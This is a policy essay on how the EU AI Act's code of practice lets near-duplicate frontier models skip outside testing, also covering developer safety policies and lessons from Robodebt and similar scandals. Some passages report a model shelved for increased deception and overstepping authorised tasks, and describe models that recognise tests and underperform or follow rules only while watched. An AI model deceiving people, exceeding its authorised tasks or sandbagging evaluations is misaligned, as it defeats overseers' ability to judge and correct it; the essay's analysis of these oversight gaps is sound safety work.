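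## AI models that skip tests because they resemble earlier ones

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and software agents. These models count as AI on any reading of the Act's definition, so the difficulty is how thoroughly a company must check a new model that closely resembles an old one. A code of practice for these duties lets a company skip some checks on a model it finds to be "similarly safe or safer".

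Independent experts wrote the code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security part. Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot are not listed as signatories.

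The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For each such model, a company must study at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model. Appendix 2 contains the rules on similar models. Most of these rules apply to one risk at a time, so a new model could count as similar for biological weapons and still need the full review for cyberattacks.

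### Choosing a safe reference model

A company needs an earlier model to compare the new one with, which the code calls a safe reference model. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, has the report.
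2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models, and for any other model if the company has all the information a full assessment would need.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the market-date option, a model can become a reference even if no one has assessed it under the code, much as devices from before 1976 can serve as predicates in the US. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. All three could therefore qualify if nothing has since cast doubt on their safety.

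A model's clean record on the market is weak evidence that it won't cause a catastrophe. After one year without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about three a year. The better reason to trust older models is that they couldn't do much. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* describes how easily testers could check a model like GPT-3. A tester asked it multiple-choice biology questions, saw that it was less useful than browsing the internet, and concluded that it was safe to release. That reasoning applies to a new model only if it is about as weak as the old one.

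The code does require this, which makes the market-date option less worrying than it looks. A new model must not score noticeably higher than its reference, so a model from mid-2025 can serve as the reference only for a new model no more capable than the best models of mid-2025. In practice, this option will mostly help small, cheap models.

### Three tests for the new model

Once a company has a reference, it can treat a new model as similarly safe or safer if the model passes three tests:

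1. **Scenarios.** After going through the ways the new model could cause harm, the company doesn't foresee any that are materially different from those for the reference.
2. **Benchmarks.** On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks have to cover both general abilities and abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
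3. **Known differences.** The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

Suppose the reference model can answer chemistry questions, and the new model answers them equally well but can also operate laboratory equipment. The new model passes the benchmark test but probably fails the scenario test, because someone could use it to make a dangerous substance without the skill to do the work by hand.

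The margin of error in the benchmark test can be large. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points,

and the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points. The new model would have to score about 11 points below the reference before the company could be 95% confident that it was no more capable. With 1,000 questions, 3.6 points would be enough. Comparing the models' answers question by question would usually narrow the margin further. The code tells companies to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors, but it doesn't say how wide.

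#### Could small gains add up?

Because a company may disregard minor gains, a series of similar models could drift away from the properly reviewed one, as medical devices have through predicate creep. This depends on whether a similar model can itself become a reference. To do so, it must have completed the full risk assessment, and the code is unclear about whether a model that used the exemptions has. One passage covers when companies must go back and complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that a model with exemptions hasn't completed it. If so, every comparison goes back to a fully assessed model or to one from before the code, and the drift stops after one step. The drift could continue with every release if a model with exemptions does count as fully assessed.

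### What a similar model is spared

A company with a similarly safe or safer model can skip four things:

- testing by independent outside evaluators before release
- free access for outside evaluators after release, which would include the version with the fewest safeguards and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers
- an updated report to the AI Office every six months, which the code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models (the new model must be similar for every risk the company has identified)
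- publishing a summary of the report on the model.

The company still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a report explaining why the reference model and the new model meet the conditions. The exemptions therefore mostly remove scrutiny by outsiders, who are most likely to notice if the company was wrong to call the two models similar.

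Outside testing isn't guaranteed for other models either. A company can go without it if it starts looking for a qualified evaluator early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A separate rule exempts a model from the code's security measures if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible with regard to theft, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

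An earlier model can also lose its status as a reference, for instance if criminals turn out to have used it in a major cyberattack. The company then has six months to find another reference or do everything it skipped. The new model may have the same fault, but Appendix 2 doesn't require the company to withdraw it during those six months. Other parts of the code do require action if the company finds the risks unacceptable.

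### When developers reassess their own models

The large developers also have their own safety policies, which they apply worldwide. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. In its original 2024 review, METR found that each policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The companies commit to testing whether their models are getting close to these thresholds, but they differ in what makes them test again.

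The most recent text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, under which the company publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis for a new release only if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or from automating research, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. Within a risk report, it expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping.

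Whether a public release requires a separate analysis therefore depends on the model's capability. If a new model were no more capable than the last but more inclined to deceive people, this rule would not require one, and the next risk report might be months away. Anthropic could still describe the problem in the system card, the document about a model's abilities and safety tests that developers publish with the model.

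Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the bar for "highly capable" very high. The bar is the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has since said in a November 2026 securities filing that it has met it. Anthropic based that claim on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, so it isn't clear whether any current model counts as highly capable.

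The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) gives the versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies that were in use in November 2025, and either may have changed since. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't address. That includes every new frontier model, a smaller update with an unexpectedly large gain, and an old model that OpenAI releases in a significantly different way, for example by letting customers retrain it.

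Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It calls for another assessment if a later version of the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

OpenAI's rule is the best of the three at catching a change of use, because a different kind of release can trigger a new assessment even when the model is the same. All three companies decide for themselves whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work fits the EU's code.

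### Does a known technique mean a known risk?

Nearly all of these models are large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and are then trained further on tasks. The recent record suggests that new models of this kind can differ noticeably from earlier ones in how dangerous they are, so knowing the technique is not enough to know the risk.

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material undid less than a sixth of the 57.5-point rise. The rest of the rise presumably came mostly from better general skills, such as programming and working through long problems,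 which are also what customers pay for. A reviewer who knew only that Moonshot had used the usual technique to remove the hacking material might well have expected the new model to be worse at hacking than its predecessor.

Scores in mathematics rose even more. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The revision makes the two scores less than perfectly comparable, but it can't plausibly account for a rise of more than 90 points in 14 months.

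These are conspicuous cases, and updates that change little don't make the news, but METR's findings are more systematic. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If so, a company can't safely assume that the next model will differ from the current one only as much as the current one differed from the last.

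#### The code compares scores

None of this is a strong objection to Appendix 2, because the code requires measurements and doesn't excuse a model for using a familiar technique. If Moonshot had signed the code and proposed the previous Kimi model as the reference for cyberattacks, scores of 81% and 33% would have immediately ruled it out. On this point the code is much better than the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, which treat years of use as a reason to exclude a system.

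The benchmarks must still be hard enough to distinguish a much better model. GPT-6 Astra scored within 2.4 points of the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model that was far better at math could score at most 2.4 points higher. A company that used such a benchmark would probably break the code's requirement that benchmarks be state of the art, but someone has to keep writing harder ones for companies to use.

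#### Are the changes predictable?

Another reply is that developers can often forecast a model's performance before they train it. A scaling law relates performance to the resources that go into a model. In a common form, the model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, is

*L* = *L*₀ + *aC*⁻ᵇ,

where *C* is the amount of computing used in training, and *L*₀, *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much computing would reduce the part of the loss above *L*₀ by about 11%. That is a small, smooth change, and a regulator could plan for it.

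A smooth improvement in average error can produce a sudden improvement at a particular task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts. At 97% per step it succeeds in 54%, and at 99% in 82%. Evaluators could predict this by measuring the success rate per step, but would probably be surprised if they tracked only average error or only completed attacks.

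The trend in the loss can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026) calculates from figures published by OpenAI that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

Anthropic's view seems to have become more cautious. In remarks from October 2024 that are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some tests hadn't been designed to show how far a model was from a threshold. It saw little risk in this "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

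#### The cost of testing everything

Full testing of every minor update would be slow. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. A company that updated a model every month would almost always have a version in evaluation, and would need qualified outsiders for each one.

Testing too often can also make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushing the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. A hurried tester may conclude that a model can't do a task it would succeed at if given better instructions.

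The experts who led the drafting wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Most of those will be well behind the best. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called the clause on safer models "pretty broad ranging" and named it among the provisions that keep the code focused on the frontier. That seems to me the right purpose, because an outside evaluator will learn more from a month with the most capable model than with a weaker copy of last year's.

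A company can also release models less often. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security work could keep up.

### What light benchmarks can miss

Two models can get the same benchmark scores and still differ in what they have access to, who uses them or how they tend to behave. But the benchmark test is the only one of the three that produces a number, so a busy company may be tempted to rely on it alone.

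Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks fit the EU's list of risky abilities and tendencies. They had an AI model sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the items on the list, and found a poor match. Developers had not designed these benchmarks to measure systemic risks. A company can choose more suitable benchmarks, as the code directs, but good scores on the best-known ones are little help in assessing those risks.

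#### Same scores, different tools

Suppose a company wants to release model B and use its older model A as the reference for cyberattack risk. Both get 60% on a benchmark of single steps in an attack. Model A can only write text, while model B can run programs, read the error messages and try again, up to three times per step. An attack takes five steps, and all of them have to work.

| | Model A | Model B |
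|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 60% | 60% |
| Attempts at each step | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of completing a step | 60% | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% |
| Chance of completing the attack | 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% | 0.936⁵ ≈ 72% |

Model B is about nine times as likely to succeed, although it has no more knowledge than model A. The example assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of working and that a failed attempt doesn't alert the target. If the model fails because it lacks necessary knowledge, trying again won't help, and the gap will be smaller.

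A company that followed the whole code would notice the difference. The code requires it to test a model with the tools it expects people to use, so model B should have taken the benchmark with its tools and scored higher. The scenario test should also catch the difference, because model B can carry out an attack that model A could only describe. The wording of the known-differences test is less helpful because it lists abilities, tendencies and safeguards but not access to tools, which the code classes separately as an "affordance". Only the catch-all about other reasonable grounds would cover tool access.

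Companies often add tools after release, when the comparison is already finished. Under the code, additional tools may be a reason to update the report on a model. If a company's own change calls for an update, the company must finish a new risk assessment before releasing that change. Customers can also connect a model to tools that its developer has never heard of.

#### New uses

A model can become riskier when its developer loosens restrictions on its use, even if the model doesn't change. Some developers run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users, such as biologists, a version with fewer restrictions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on the standard public version and that trusted access programmes receive less consistent attention. Test scores for the standard version don't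 show what a dishonest member of the programme could do with the less restricted one.

Records of real use can fill part of this gap. At a July 2026 meeting with the code's signatories, the AI Office said that data on how people use a model can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). But these data are available only after people start using the model.

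#### Changed behaviour

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

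The model looks like a modest update to GPT-6 Astra from its version number, and a reviewer who relied on that resemblance could have missed the problem. A capability benchmark wouldn't reveal it, because a model can become more deceptive without becoming more capable. The case also counts in favour of companies' own testing, since OpenAI found the fault and held the model back.

Under the code, a change like this would fail the known-differences test once the company found it. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed adding safety benchmarks to the usual capability triggers, so that a bad result on either could prompt a closer look.

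Developers also rely on experience with earlier models to judge how new ones will behave. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with its previous models makes such misalignment unlikely. The other three concern deliberately adverse training, the specific training of the new models and direct tests of their behaviour. Experience is reasonable evidence as part of such a case but would be much weaker alone, particularly as METR concluded in its review (November 2026) that the report had understated how fast Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

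#### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, or follow rules during testing that it would break elsewhere. Equal scores would then show only that two models perform alike when they know someone is testing them. The code tells companies to minimise this problem in their evaluations, and Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

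The problem is worse for comparisons with old models. If the older model couldn't recognise tests and the new one can, the older score is a valid measurement but the newer one may not be. The new model could then look similar to the older one because it is more capable.

### Who checks the comparison?

The company chooses the reference, picks the benchmarks and decides which gains are minor. The AI Office can question those choices. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

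In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to documents won't be enough. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide.

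When a company treats a model as similar to an earlier one, the code requires it to justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office. But the company doesn't have to publish a summary of that report, so outside researchers may never learn that the model faced lighter requirements or which older model it was compared with.

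## What evidence should override familiarity

In all six cases below, there was a specific reason for doubt before most of the harm occurred, and usually the people who could have acted already knew about it.

| Case | What was familiar | What changed | Warning before most of the harm | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle booster joint | O-rings in the Titan rocket | The rings had to hold the main gas pressure | A NASA engineer called the joint unacceptable in 1977 | NASA, Thiokol |
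| Metal-on-metal hips | Hips with plastic cups | Metal cups came back in the 1990s | Poor results from earlier metal cups | Manufacturers, the FDA |
| A-level grades | National tables based on GCSE results | A school's past results set each pupil's grade | In tests, over a fifth of grades were wrong in every subject | Ofqual, the Education Secretary |
| Robodebt | Averaging as a last resort | An average became proof of a debt | Policy and legal advice in late 2014 | Two departments and their ministers |
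| Dutch childcare model | Logistic regression in lending | It chose whose benefits to hold back | The deputy ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013 | Toeslagen, the finance ministry |
| DUO's formula | Investigators' rules of thumb | DUO scored every student with the larger grant | Project papers in 2010 noted the many surnames that did not sound Dutch | DUO, the education ministry |

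### Did familiarity cause the harm?

Unlawful policy explains much of Robodebt and part of both Dutch cases, where the data protection authority found discrimination. It explains little about the A-level grades, which followed a minister's direction. It also doesn't explain why averaging produced so many wrong debts in Robodebt.

Haste explains the A-level case well, since Ofqual had less than five months, and it contributed to Robodebt and the Dutch childcare model. But it doesn't explain DUO, which had 11 years to measure whom its formula selected. Savings targets drove Robodebt and encouraged the childcare checks, but the A-level model wasn't meant to save money.

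Weak appeals explain how long the harm lasted better than why it began. English pupils couldn't challenge their ranking, and the Australian department kept averaging incomes after a tribunal had cancelled debts based on averages. Few of the people Toeslagen selected went to court. Better appeals would have exposed some of these faults sooner, but only after people had lost money or a university place.

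These explanations don't rule out familiarity, so showing that it mattered requires evidence that someone gave it as a reason for light review. Officials defended Robodebt's averaging as established practice, but the evidence that this persuaded anyone else is mixed. Each time NASA accepted damaged O-rings, the decision became a documented precedent for the next. Toeslagen's 2018 memo documents similar complacency, but only years after the launch.

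Familiarity's role in the A-levels and DUO cases is only an inference, and a weak one for the A-levels because Ofqual tested its model so extensively. Rules provide the best-documented examples. US device law makes resemblance to an older device a ground for clearance, and the European Commission's guidelines mention many years of use as a sign that a system isn't AI.

### Nine kinds of override evidence

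Override evidence is evidence that should send a fast-tracked system back to full review. Familiarity was rarely the only reason for a light review, so this evidence should concern how the system is used and what results it produces. An official can check both without knowing why colleagues reviewed the system lightly. The numerical thresholds below are suggestions, and an agency could defend others if it sets them before it knows which systems they will affect.

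1. **A new use.** The output decides something, or affects a kind of person, that the technique's track record doesn't cover. An official can check this by writing one sentence about the old use and one about the new.
2. **A jump in scale.** The system will affect at least ten times as many people a year as it did at the last review.
3. **A human check removed.** Someone used to examine the evidence before a result took effect and could change it, and now nobody does.
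4. **The burden of proof moved.** A result now stands unless the person affected disproves it, where the agency once had to find evidence.
5. **Individual accuracy untested.** Nobody has compared the results with the right answers for a random sample of people under real conditions, or someone has and the system failed.
6. **Errors that hit one group together.** People who share a circumstance, such as irregular pay, get wrong results at least one and a half times as often as others, or there is a specific reason to expect this.
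7. **Decisions often reversed on appeal.** More than a quarter of at least 20 decided challenges succeed, or tribunals keep rejecting the same step in the calculation.
8. **Harm that is hard to undo.** A correction within three months would not put the person back where they were.
9. **A measured rise in capability or autonomy.** The new version scores higher than the reviewed one on a relevant ability by more than the margin of error, has gained tools, or takes more steps without permission.

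The next table gives the earliest date on which an official could reasonably have applied each item.

| Evidence | A-levels | Robodebt | Childcare model | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New use | Spring 2020 | June 2014 | April 2013 | 2012 |
| Jump in scale | Spring 2020 | Late 2014 | August 2013 (planned) | 2012 |
| Human check removed | 18 March 2020 | November 2014 | No | No |
| Burden of proof moved | By August 2020 | July 2015 | August 2013 | No record of it |
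| Individual accuracy untested | June 2020 | 2014 (failed) | April 2013 | 2012 |
| Errors hit one group | Before results day | 2014 | 2013 | February 2010 |
| Often reversed on appeal | Too late to help | By mid-2018 | Date unknown | No known rate |
| Hard to undo | Spring 2020 | July 2015 | April 2013 | 2012 (partly) |
| Rise in capability | No | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Ofqual tested individual accuracy, but with perfect rankings, so the item applies from June 2020, when the teachers' real rankings arrived. Toeslagen's officials checked each selected claim, but didn't know why the model had picked it. DUO could refund its fines, but it couldn't establish afterwards where students had lived. Its use changed again from 2015, as vocational students came to make up most of the scheme.

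Even so, at least five items applied to each system by the end of its first year. Reversals on appeal came late or not at all, so an agency that waits for them will already have harmed many people.

The shuttle joint was a new use of the O-ring from the design stage, and an error could kill a crew. Engineers hadn't established how the joint behaved in the cold, and from November 1981 they had seen unexpected erosion. The metal hips put a material with a poor record into an otherwise trusted design, and removing a bad one required another operation. Their use also grew, though the date of a tenfold jump is unclear. The items about appeals, the burden of proof and autonomy don't really fit either case.

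Errors in Amsterdam's Smart Check were concentrated in one group in May 2022 and again in the 2023 pilot. The city acted on the evidence both times.

Capability didn't rise in the four welfare and exam cases, because a fixed calculation such as dividing income by 26 doesn't become more powerful. The item is meant for AI models, whose abilities can change while their technique and use stay the same. It would have applied in October 2026 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking than its predecessor. It would also have applied by September 2026 to GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

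The list was derived from the scandals, so its close fit with them is not good evidence that it works. A fair test would also count the harmless systems that the list sends to full review.

### When is a review worth its cost?

An agency should review a system when the expected harm that the review would prevent exceeds the review's cost. The expected harm prevented is

*p* × *q* × *N* × *s* × *h*,

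where *p* is the chance that the system has a serious fault, *q* is the chance that a review would find the fault and get it fixed, *N* is the number of people affected before the fault would otherwise come to light, *s* is the share of them it would wrong, and *h* is the harm to each. Here are two invented schemes.

| | Town parking permits | National benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
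| Chance that review fixes it (*q*) | 50% | 50% |
| People affected (*N*) | 400 | 400,000 |
| Share wronged (*s*) | 20% | 20% |
| Harm per person (*h*) | £50 | £1,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | £200 | £4 million |
| Cost of review | £5,000 | £200,000 |

The town should skip the review, but the national agency should do it. The agency could justify skipping it only if the chance of a serious fault were below 0.5%. By the rule of three, showing this from a clean record alone would take about 600 comparable schemes without a serious fault, and no country has such a record.

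Uncertainty about *p* can change whether the review is worth doing. Suppose an official at the national agency is 90% sure that the technique's good record applies, in which case the chance of a fault is 0.1%. If the record doesn't apply, the chance is 10%. If the official uses only the likelier figure, the expected harm prevented is £40,000, which is less than the review costs. But the average chance of a fault is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%, which makes the expected harm prevented £436,000. That is more than twice the cost of the review, almost entirely because of the 10% chance that the record doesn't apply.

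These figures assume that nobody could repair the harm later. If the agency would quickly find and fully repair 90% of it anyway, the review would prevent only £43,600 of harm, and the agency could launch the scheme and monitor it. Irreversible harm can also justify reviewing a small system. If the town used its calculation to choose which of 400 tenants to evict, and a wrongful eviction did £20,000 of harm, the review would prevent £80,000 of harm for £5,000.

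A pilot is often better than either a full launch or a long review. Based on the national figures, trying the system on 2,000 people would cause an expected £4,360 of harm, and a good test would probably reveal the fault before it reached the other 398,000. But a pilot helps only if someone acts on the results, and nobody acted on the results of Robodebt's pilots.

Most of the nine items change a number in this calculation. A new use raises *p*, a jump in scale raises *N*, and a high reversal rate suggests a higher *s*. Errors concentrated in one group are harder to include, because total harm is the same whether it falls on one group or is spread across everyone. These errors should count separately, both for fairness and because averages can hide them.

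The calculation is also easy to manipulate. The Australian government expected its package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so an official could have claimed that a three-month delay would cost A$85 million. But money taken from people who don't owe it isn't a benefit to the public. An agency should leave such savings out until it has shown that the debts are real, and someone outside the project should set the figures.

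### False alarms and box-ticking

Nine items will produce many false alarms if any one of them triggers a full review. Suppose each applies to one harmless system in ten, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, of harmless systems would need a full review. Requiring two items would cut this to 23%, but would exempt a system whose only problem was that it could evict people by mistake.

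It would be better for a single item to trigger a new estimate of the expected harm, which might take an afternoon. The agency would do a full review only if the estimate or a serious concern about fairness justified it. The review could also be narrow. If far more people are affected but nothing else has changed, the agency might just check a random sample of results.

Officials could get any system past the list by answering "no" to all nine questions. To prevent this, they should have to cite a document, such as a test report, for each "no", and "don't know" should count as "yes". Someone independent should also fully review a few randomly chosen systems that passed. Otherwise the agency would learn only about the systems its form had flagged, much as Toeslagen learned mostly about the claims its model had selected.

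### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government already sorts systems by use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies whether or not the system is AI, but only to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It would cover a new scheme like Robodebt, but might not cover a formula that a department was already using in 2019.

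Departments have to complete a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage of those points that a system scores determines its level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26–50%
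- Level III (high): 51–75%
- Level IV (very high): 76–100%

Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement. Every level requires legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way to challenge decisions.

Questions about the algorithm are worth at most 15 points, or 9% of the total. Questions about the impact, including how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, are worth 52 points, and questions about the data are worth 55. This weighting is sensible because a simple technique can lower a system's score only slightly.

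The scoring has two serious weaknesses, however. Because the points are added together, a system with all 52 impact points and none in other areas would score 31% and count as moderate. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but grave, permanent harm doesn't guarantee a high level. And if officials don't know an answer, the instructions tell them to pick the option with the lowest score, so a department that has never looked for a problem can get a lower level than one that looked and found it.

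Good safeguards can also lower the level. A department answers 41 further questions about its safeguards, and if it earns at least 80% of the points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. A system with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, and so from Level III to Level II. That may be fair if the safeguards work, but the department assesses them itself.

A department can change a system's level only by completing a new assessment, so no official can waive it. The department must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, which should catch most new uses.

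There is little public evidence of how well departments comply. They are supposed to publish their assessments, and Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that "some are" available. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, but the list includes early research and can't be used to count missing assessments. *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) proposed that departments sign a confirmation of compliance, which suggests the government couldn't take compliance for granted.

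### The US "high-impact" category

The United States has one threshold instead of four levels. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. Under it, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, among other things. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding who gets benefits, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants.

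Before launching high-impact AI, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment, which someone not involved in development must review. The agency must also monitor the results, train the staff who use the system, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and invite feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI.

OMB also specifies that no system is too simple to count as AI, whatever the type of model or the number of parameters. This is much better than the EU guidelines' treatment of regression, and the Dutch childcare model would clearly have counted as AI under it. But the memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or, probably, DUO's formula.

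Under the memorandum, agencies should still streamline approval for uses that have a closely related context and a substantially similar risk profile. Those similarities are a sounder basis for faster approval than a shared technique. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report many off-the-shelf commercial products together, unless the use is high-impact.

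An agency can avoid the minimum practices in two other ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding, in writing, that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. An official can also determine that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

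Agencies have decided that AI uses are not high-impact far more often than they have issued waivers. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a document-search tool that it didn't class as high-impact.

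#### What counts as a "principal basis"?

Toeslagen's model determined who had to wait months for money, but the agency could have argued that the model was never the principal basis for a decision, because an official checked every claim it selected. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover the childcare model, but also many trivial tools, so it would also need a threshold for the size of the effect.

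In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that the office wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies. A policy analyst quoted in the article welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that AI summaries and recommendations could strongly affect who gets hired.

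The analyst's objection is persuasive, because human review can be superficial or make matters worse. At DUO, manual selection tripled the disparity the formula had produced. An agency that relies on independent review should show that the review works, for example by having some officials judge a sample of applicants without seeing the AI's recommendation. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, similarly accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of citing human review to avoid classing its tools as high-risk.

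#### Compliance in 2026

In 2025, federal agencies classed 445 of their roughly 3,600 reported AI uses as high-impact. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

Some of those gaps may have closed around the April deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had 215 of the 445 uses according to GovExec (2026), filled in the compliance fields for the 90 it had deployed and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update when FedScoop reported.

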